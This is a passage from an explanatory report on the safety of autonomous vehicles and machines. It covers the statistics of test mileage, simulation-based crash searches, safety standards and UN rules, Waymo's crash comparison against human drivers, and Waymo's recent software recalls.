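Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that this leaves workers without AI-specific legal protection in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognize a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but they point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

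Their example applies only partly to self-evolving systems and autonomous machines, because the Machinery Regulation requires both to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the records are for national authorities, so a warehouse safety representative may still be unable to find out why the brake failed. The regulation also has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data quality, which matter most for the misses described in earlier sections.

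### Missing crash data

No public source gives a crash rate for driverless tractors, haul trucks or construction machines that could be compared with the rate for human-driven ones. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, but no similar national database covers off-road machines.

Western Australia's incident reports explain individual events well, but they are selected for their lessons and omit operating hours, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Companies publish how much material their trucks move. If each truck at Roy Hill carries about 250 tonnes, 500 million tonnes is roughly 2 million loads, but without a count of collisions and near misses, this shows only the scale of the operation. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020) was the first study to evaluate such incidents at a mine, more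 than a decade after the first driverless trucks began hauling ore.

Confidentiality also limits research on detection. The data from *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (2026), a study of monitoring in underground mines, are private because of the mine operator's requirements, so other researchers cannot check the results on the same recordings.

The available figures on farm deaths are too broad to show how many collision detectors could have prevented. *Harvest time can be dangerous for farmers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 175 US farmers, ranchers and agricultural managers died in workplace incidents in 2024, a rate of 19.4 per 100,000 full-time workers. That total covers every cause of death at work, including tractor overturns and falls, and does not show how many people were struck by machines.

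## Testing before release

Companies test a driverless system on public roads with a safety driver, on test tracks and in simulation before they release it. Road testing is the most realistic method, but deaths are so rare that no company can drive enough miles before release to show that its system causes no more deaths than human drivers do.

### How many miles would be enough

A system that causes F deaths per mile has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, used this to calculate how far test cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than F:

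n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

To show with 95% confidence that an automated driving system has a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure is based on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A system with that rate would average three deaths over 275 million miles and would have a one in 20 chance of none. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

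The latest full-year rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which would raise the distance to 294 million. The full-year figure is the better basis because the first half of a year is usually safer than the second. In 2025 the quarterly rates were 1.05, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.15.

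The required test distance depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the year. State death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, which correspond to test distances of 637 million and 188 million miles. The national rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so leaving them out lowers the human death rate and lengthens the test.

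All these distances assume that nobody dies. With one death, the cars must drive about 431 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, 572 million. Even a system twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death.

Stronger claims take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a system 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the system 44, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little at 44 deaths, and it doesn't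 apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution.

Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 125 million miles are enough to estimate a similar injury rate to within 20%. However, a system with fewer minor crashes may not have fewer fatal ones, because many deaths involve high speed or darkness, unlike many minor crashes.

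The calculation also treats the system as fixed, but companies update their software often. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, still finds the calculation useful for exposing overconfident claims. The post adds that developers already have reasons for confidence before test driving begins, and that test driving should add to them.

If earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that a system is twice as safe as human drivers and 10% likely that it is twice as dangerous, 100 million miles without a death reduces the probability that it is more dangerous to about 2%. This takes far fewer than 272 million miles, but the conclusion depends on the starting figure of 90%, which has to come from other kinds of testing.

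### Too few crashes to learn from

Rarity also makes training difficult. At 30 mph and ten images a second, a camera would record about 109 billion images for each death on US roads. Training changes a network mostly in response to frequent errors, so very rare situations have almost no effect.

Recordings also contain few crashes, because test drivers brake in time to avoid most of them. Public datasets such as nuScenes consist almost entirely of drives without a collision. A network's data may therefore include many dangerous moments, nearly all of which end safely.

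Engineers can make rare events common in simulation and correct for it afterward, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 2% of those cases. A simulation that copies real traffic needs 500,000 encounters on average to produce one crash. If engineers make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all encounters, a crash occurs about once in 100 encounters. They then count each crash as 0.0002 of a crash, the real frequency of hard braking divided by the simulated one, and recover the true rate. The result is only as accurate as the estimate that hard braking happens once in 10,000 encounters. It also cannot account for a hazard that nobody put into the simulation.

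### Test tracks

On a track, engineers drive a real car toward soft targets shaped like vehicles and people, as in the emergency braking tests described earlier. These runs test the car's real sensors, brakes and tires, and engineers can repeat them under nearly identical conditions.

Testers can do only a limited number of runs. Ten car speeds, five light levels, five pedestrian outfits, four walking speeds and three degrees of concealment make 3,000 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing each combination once would take 500 hours. Even then, a single run of each would reveal little about a car that fails one time in 20.

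A system can also do well on a fixed set of tests with only a narrow skill. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After small changes to the course, human champions easily beat it.

### Replaying recorded drives

Replay feeds sensor data from past drives to new software. It suits detectors because a detector's output does not affect what the sensors recorded. A company can run a new version of a detector on many hours of old recordings and list every pedestrian that the previous version found and the new one missed.

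Replay works less well for testing decisions. If the recorded car kept its speed and the new software brakes at 3 m/s², after two seconds the car should be 6 m behind where the camera took the next image. From then on the recording shows the wrong scene. Recorded road users also cannot react to the car.

Engineers can get around this by rebuilding the recorded scene as a simulation. In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes from an area where Waymo operated and simulated how its software would have driven in them. Such a study can show which human crashes the software would have avoided, but not which new kinds of crash it would cause.

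### Searching for crashes in simulation

Simulators differ in how much of the vehicle they test. The simplest kind gives the planner the exact position of every road user, which is fast but skips detection. Others generate camera images and lidar points, so the test covers the whole chain from sensor to brake. Both let engineers create dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, and search programs now create many of these scenes automatically.

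Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, turned ordinary nuScenes recordings into the COLLIDE dataset of 8,586 simulated collisions. Their software picks a point that the recording car will reach in 4.5 to 9 seconds and places another vehicle from the scene in contact with it there. The type of crash depends largely on the angle between the two vehicles, which is about 0 degrees for a rear-end crash, 20 for a lane change, 90 for a crossing or a left turn across traffic, and 180 for a crash with oncoming traffic.

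The software then draws a path to that point with a fifth-degree polynomial, which has just enough coefficients to match position, speed and acceleration at both ends. It discards any path that would leave the road or hit another road user.

Chen and colleagues also trained a network to create such attacks in new scenes, given the type of crash and the time until it happens. The network predicts how the two vehicles meet, and the software then fills in the path. In tests against a car that kept to its recorded path, 81% of the network's attacks ended in a collision, compared with 25% for the best of three earlier methods that built the path step by step. When rule-based planners drove the car and could respond, 29% to 39% of the scenarios ended in a crash, depending on the planner.

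The scenarios were less useful for improving a planner. After the researchers adjusted the settings of PDM, the planner that crashed most, its crash rate fell from 27.8% to 20.8% in left turns across traffic, but only from 72.6% to 70.4% in rear-end scenarios, and it rose from 8.1% to 8.7% in lane changes. Scenarios from the best earlier method led to almost the same gains, so the new scenarios' higher collision rate did not make them more useful for improving the planner.

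*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to search for crashes in the CARLA simulator. The smaller model, GPT-5 nano, writes one-minute scenarios that set the speeds and positions of two other cars in 10-second steps. After each scenario runs, the software records whether the tested car crashed and how soon. If results stop improving, the larger model, GPT-5 mini, suggests what the smaller one should try next.

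Across tests with the car's target speed at 60 mph and 48 mph, 90.79% of the scenarios ended in a crash. The rate was 79.09% for PAFOT, which breeds new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones, and 64.03% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator.

It is unclear how much the larger model contributed. At 60 mph, 90.8% of scenarios written with its advice led to a crash, compared with 92.6% of those written without it. This comparison is not fair, because the software uses the larger model only when the search is going badly. Ghazal and colleagues did not test other arrangements of the two models.

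These percentages do not estimate how often a car would crash in traffic, because the programs choose the other vehicles' movements to cause a crash.

### Which crashes matter

If another car cuts in 3 m ahead at highway speed and brakes as hard as it can, no software can prevent a collision by braking. Engineers have little to fix after such a crash, and if they tune the planner to avoid it, the car may keep such large gaps and slow down so often that it becomes a hazard itself. A crash found by a search is useful when a competent driver could have avoided it.

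Ghazal and colleagues call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before it, the car had either 5 m of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They calculate the stopping distance as v²/(2a) + 1.5 m, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration, set at 6.5 m/s². The table shows the results for CARLA's standard driving software.

| Target speed | Search method | Scenarios that crashed | Crashes that were avoidable | Avoidable crashes per 100 scenarios |
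|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | ChatScene | 52.4% | 23.6% | 12.4 |
| 60 mph | PAFOT | 77.7% | 30.9% | 24.0 |
| 60 mph | Teach-to-Crash | 91.1% | 39.8% | 36.7 |
| 48 mph | ChatScene | 75.7% | 78.7% | 59.5 |
| 48 mph | PAFOT | 80.5% | 30.8% | 24.7 |
| 48 mph | Teach-to-Crash | 90.5% | 80.3% | 72.5 |

The last column is the most informative. At 60 mph, more than 90 of every 100 Teach-to-Crash scenarios ended in a crash, but only about 37 exposed a problem that engineers might correct. When TransFuser, a learned driving policy, drove at 60 mph, 84.1% of the crashes were avoidable.

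The test for avoidability can count unavoidable crashes as avoidable. It leaves out reaction time, and a half-second delay at 60 mph would add 13 m to the stopping distance. It also counts a crash as avoidable if the road ahead was clear, even when another car hit the tested car from the side and braking might not have helped. Ghazal and colleagues describe the measure as weak evidence of a correctable fault. Their scenarios cover one map, two other vehicles and highway driving in sunshine, with no junctions.

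UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on highways, compares the system with a careful human driver. Its guidance models a driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk and brakes at up to 0.774 g. If a car cuts in while traveling 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 7.5 m before this driver brakes and by another 6.6 m during braking. The driver could therefore avoid a cut-in at 20 m but not one at 10 m, ignoring the time it takes to perceive the risk and for the brakes to reach full force.

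COLLIDE has no equivalent check. According to Chen and colleagues, a car can escape their oncoming and rear-end attacks only by moving sideways, so the 70% crash rate in rear-end scenarios may include crashes that no planner could have avoided.

### Generated video that leaves out the crash

Some developers now simulate driving with world models, networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see next if the car followed a given path. Engineers can use them to test a driving policy, or a car can use them to compare paths before choosing one. Both uses depend on the video showing a crash when the path would lead to one.

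*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this on 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a collision. Each model received one image from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, and generated a video from them. The researchers watched the videos and recorded whether they showed a collision.

With half a second left before impact, the models Vista and GEM showed the crash in 9% and 12% of cases, respectively. In almost two-thirds of the scenes, the generated car left its intended path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some videos, the other vehicle sped away or vanished.

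The researchers attribute this to training on recordings that nearly all end safely. They trained a third model on ordinary nuScenes driving plus 6,194 clips of real crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. This model showed the crash in 86% of cases.

A model trained on crashes might also generate them from ordinary driving, so the researchers tested it on recordings without a crash. It generated a collision in 8% of 50 ordinary dashcam clips, compared with 2% for the other two models. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. Even 1% would be too high for routine use, because real crashes are rare.

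The new model led to better choices. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, two policies each proposed a path, and only one path was good. Choosing with Vista's videos scored 0.637 out of 1, and choosing with the new model's videos scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

The researchers also recorded six trials in which a person drove a van at low speed and a dummy crossed in front of it. Once the dummy was in the van's way, the new model chose braking over driving on at all 30 moments tested, while Vista did so at 30% of them. Before the dummy moved, the new model wrongly chose braking three times in 30. The trials show that the new model can interpret real images, but they don't show that it can stop a vehicle in time, because it never controlled the van.

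### The gap between simulation and reality

A car that avoids a collision in simulation may not avoid it on the road, for reasons that range from brakes to human behavior. If a simulated car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and the real car after 0.5, the real car travels 4 m farther at 45 mph before it brakes. If the simulated car stops 2 m short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit the pedestrian at about 12 mph.

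Simulated images can be too clean, with no dirt on the lens and no unexpected reflections, so a detector may find people in them that it would miss on the road. It may also fail because of flaws that exist only in the simulated images, and engineers may then try to fix problems the real car doesn't have.

The behavior of other road users is the hardest part of driving to simulate. In the simulator that Zhou and colleagues used, even the paths of real human drivers sometimes led to collisions. Simulated drivers can also brake too readily for a car that pulls out in front of them, which makes a reckless planner look safe.

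Engineers measure how closely a simulator matches reality by running the same scenario in the simulator and on a track, then comparing when the car detects the target, when it brakes and where it stops. This works for ordinary braking but is much harder for high-speed crashes, which testers most need to simulate, because nobody can stage enough of them to compare.

### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, companies increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

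The main claim in a safety case might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe on mapped streets in one city at up to 45 mph. Narrower claims support it, for example that the taxi detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop. The evidence for the pedestrian claim could be 300 track runs, two million simulated crossings and a comparison of simulator and track results. A reviewer looks for gaps in the argument, such as track tests in which every dummy stood upright, or the lack of a comparison between simulated and real braking on wet roads.

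A safety case makes assumptions visible, but a weak step can be hard to spot in a long document. The company that writes the case usually wants to release the vehicle, so the value of the case depends heavily on who reviews it and whether that reviewer can reject it.

### What the standards require

Four documents guide most of this work. They cover different sources of danger, and manufacturers often use them together.

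| Document | Danger it addresses | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software, such as a failed brake controller | Rate each hazard and apply stricter design and testing rules to the worst ones |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without any fault, such as glare that hides a pedestrian | Identify conditions that trigger it, set acceptance criteria, test known cases and look for unknown ones |
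| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in machine-learned parts | Set safety requirements for these parts, manage training and test data, justify the remaining errors, monitor the parts in use |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Any danger from a vehicle that drives without human supervision | Write a safety case, have independent assessors review it, update it with data from the road |

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could control it. Sudden loss of braking on a highway gets the highest rating, D. At this level, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours, or about 3 billion miles at 30 mph. Many hazards get a higher rating in a driverless car because there is no driver to control them.

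Under this standard, manufacturers usually follow the V-model (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025). Engineers start with requirements for the whole vehicle and divide them into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. Testers then work back up, checking that each part, and finally the vehicle, meets its requirements. The method suits a brake controller, whose correct output engineers can specify in advance. But nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, so a detector can pass every check for software faults and still miss people.

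To deal with those misses, ISO 21448 divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers reduce the known hazardous situations by redesigning the system or narrowing its operational design domain. They look for unknown ones through long road tests and varied simulations until the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to the learned parts, including whether the training images represent the conditions of use. UL 4600 covers the complete vehicle and lists many topics that a safety case must address, but the company chooses the tests and pass marks. All four documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them.

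The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, but these apply to cars only through amendments to vehicle regulations, and only where the AI counts as a "safety component". Fernández Llorca et al. point out that the Machinery Regulation's definition of that term excludes parts a product needs in order to function. A driverless car needs nearly every part that affects safety in order to drive, so using the same definition for cars would exclude almost all of those parts.

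### The UN rules

Regulation 157 was the first binding international rule for Level 3 driving. It took effect in 2021 and initially covered speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed lane changes.

The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 cover automated driving much more broadly. They combine several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one set of track tests. Manufacturers must show that they manage safety systematically, present a safety case, and monitor and report on vehicles after sale. Track tests and drives on public roads check the manufacturer's claims, and manufacturers that rely on simulation must show that it is credible.

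Countries will apply the UN rules differently. In Europe and Japan, authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, and countries in the same UN agreement recognize each other's approvals. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and will have to follow the UN rules only if NHTSA adopts corresponding ones.

### What a pass does not show

Passing a set of scenarios gives only a loose upper limit on the crash rate. If a car gets through 1,000 independent scenarios without a crash, its true failure rate in such scenarios could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If it meets a comparable situation every 10,000 miles, it could crash once every 3.3 million miles. If more than one in 27 of those crashes were fatal, this type of situation alone would make the car deadlier than human drivers. The limit is even looser if the 1,000 scenarios are variations on a few dozen recorded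 scenes, because they are then not independent.

Passing a test also shows only that the system handles the situations the testers included. Cruise's post-collision rules did not handle the case of a person lying under the car, and a test only for faults would not have revealed the problem.

A pass also does not automatically apply to the next version of the software. Retraining can lower a detector's scores, as happened with the YOLOv12 model described earlier. Companies therefore rerun large sets of recorded and simulated scenarios after each change. Track tests are slower to repeat, and miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

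## The crash and recall record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have driven farther in service than any company could drive them in testing before release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed five recalls because its cars responded incorrectly to school buses, floods, police officers and closed freeway lanes.

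### What operators have to report

The NHTSA order that makes carmakers report crashes involving driver assistance also covers automated driving systems. Operators must report any crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury, as well as many with only minor damage. The reports do not establish who was at fault. A typical entry, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), concerns a Waymo that collided with a passenger car while changing lanes on an Arizona freeway. According to the entry, the weather was clear, the Waymo was towed, no airbags deployed and the injury severity was unknown.

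Raw counts of these reports are a poor measure of safety. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would report such a minor crash to the police. The number of reports can also rise as a fleet grows, even if its crash rate is falling, so a fair comparison requires the miles driven, which Waymo publishes for each city.

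### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment in any vehicle and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These percentages imply that Waymo had 3 serious crashes instead of about 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024.

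The table breaks down the injury crashes by type. A secondary crash is one that follows an earlier collision.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
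| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human benchmark. A likely reason is that a car has little control over who hits it from behind. Each crash between two cars involves one that strikes and one that is struck, so about half of the 169 front-to-rear cases expected at the benchmark rate would be cars hit from behind. A fleet that was struck as often as other cars but never struck anyone would have about 85 such crashes, and Waymo had 88. This match does not prove the explanation, because Waymo's cars could be occasionally striking others while braking in ways that make other drivers hit them less often. Researchers could check this against the federal reports.

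The figures have changed little as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes over the 220 million miles it had driven by the end of March, and the same 82% reductions in airbag and injury crashes.

### How certain the figures are

Waymo treats crashes as rare, independent events whose counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how much counts vary by chance around a given average. For a count of 3 serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 is exact, that interval implies a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The same calculation gives 84% to 97% for pedestrian crashes and 36% to 58% for front-to-rear crashes.

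Some of the figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which appears as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over the same distance about 15% of the time.

The total of 271.3 million miles is close to the distance that the calculation in the testing section requires cars to drive without a death. However, Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether the company's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

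### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, except freeways.

A fair comparison also depends on whether the rates count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles does no worse than they do, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both driverless cars and human drivers. For the whole US in 2022, counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

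Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within a county. In a hypothetical county, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. A quarter of their driving is downtown, so they average 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of 5, so a rate of 3 would be 40% below its benchmark, even though it equals the county average. The actual adjusted injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

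The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

### Objections to the comparison

The correction for unreported crashes favors Waymo because it raises the human total. It is based on a national estimate, but reporting rates may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human total would fall from about 1,024 to 696 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%, so most of the benefit would remain.

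Waymo may have undercounted its own serious crashes, which is harder to assess. It needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the severity as unknown if it doesn't have the report when it publishes. Reports are most likely to be missing for the latest months. Still, if seven more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo would have 10 against 58, a reduction of 83%.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes it the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes the number of crashes on today's streets, but a lower standard than careful driving. If half of the human injury crashes involved impaired or distracted drivers who drove few of the miles, Waymo's 183 crashes would be about 64% fewer than the other drivers would have over the same distance. The true share is uncertain, and Waymo points out that nobody has good figures for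 how many miles impaired people drive.

Driving conditions depend on time of day as well as location. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match its cars and human drivers by hour. The benchmark is too low, and understates Waymo's advantage, if the taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

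Leaving out freeways is a more serious gap, because collisions at freeway speed are more dangerous and a good result on surface streets is weak evidence about how a car will behave at 65 mph. The incidents that led California to act in November 2026 also happened on freeways.

Waymo employees also designed the comparison and wrote the main studies behind it. The studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Waymo releases the crash report numbers, miles and benchmarks, so others can repeat the calculations. Outsiders still depend on Waymo to report the crashes accurately. NHTSA can investigate discrepancies, which matters because Cruise's first reports to the agency omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

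### Outside checks and other operators

Outside researchers have reviewed the method more often than they have proposed alternatives. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in Waymo's June release that the company had driven enough miles for direct comparisons with human drivers. She found the consistency across cities reassuring. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, has compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against people driving recent car models. This addresses two of the objections, because claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police and newer cars are a tougher benchmark. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the comparison, so it is not fully independent.

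Other operators file the same kind of federal report, but like the reports on driver assistance, it does not include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, praised Waymo for publishing detailed crash and mileage data and hoped other companies would do the same.

### Five recalls in a year

Driverless taxi operators own their cars, so in a recall the operator reports the safety defect to NHTSA and then changes the software or limits where the cars go. The cars rarely have to go to a garage.

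| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Limits based on weather and maps |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signal | Software update |
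| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |

Most of these failures caused no collision, and in several the software had detected the hazard but the car then responded wrongly.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on too early.

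NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The first known case was on September 22, 2025, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus that still had its arm out.

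Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

According to the filing, a car's sensors could still detect pedestrians while it drove past a bus. This is only partly reassuring, because the bus can hide a child who is about to step into the car's path.

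On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents that prompted it happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, which is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

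Incidents continued after the fix, so it did not end the problem, but it may have made them less frequent. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and almost a year between the update and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. School holidays and the growth of the fleet also complicate the comparison. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents, which may be a different fault.

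### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as affecting higher-speed roads and warns that a car entering deep water can lose control.

The filing does not explain why the software continued driving. One plausible reason is the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Shallow puddles are far more common than floods, and stopping in a fast lane for every puddle would risk rear-end crashes. A driver can judge depth from a submerged curb or the cars ahead, but those cues are hard to turn into a dependable rule.

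Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In May it also paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio over flooded roads, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns*. These restrictions narrow the operational design domain, so the cars encounter fewer floods, but they do not make the software stop at floodwater. In its recall letter, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

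### Police hand signals

An officer directing traffic can overrule lights, signs and lane markings, so a car has to recognize the officer, interpret the gesture and keep obeying it. Waymo's recall concerns the last step. After stopping for an officer's signal, a car could enter the intersection without permission, according to Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer before something temporarily blocked its view of them. Tracking software is known to lose people when they are hidden, but here the car also needed to retain the officer's instruction. A human driver told to wait knows that the order still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished the software update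 on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

Police had reported related problems before. San Francisco's deputy police chief told the Police Executive Research Forum that the cars "have tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control", and that some had stopped for motorcycle officers and then driven around them. According to Police1, a Waymo in Los Angeles drove through an intersection that police cruisers had blocked while officers held a suspect at gunpoint, but nobody was hurt.

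Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is partly social. People wave one another through junctions and improvise when traffic lights fail, and no rulebook covers every arrangement they might make.

### Closed freeway lanes: the first recall

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. In spring 2026 its cars began driving into construction zones.

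| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars that entered a closed area |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Not listed here | 8 |
| November 9 | Not listed here | 3 |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case a better detector would not have helped, because the planner ranked entering the zone as less dangerous than those hazards.

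Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures, then restricted it again on May 19. Its safety board decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and the company began installing new software on June 16. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote staff give more help to cars that had entered a zone. Freeway service began to return on June 25. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted this as the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet.

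### The repeat incidents and California's ban

Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred after the update, between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

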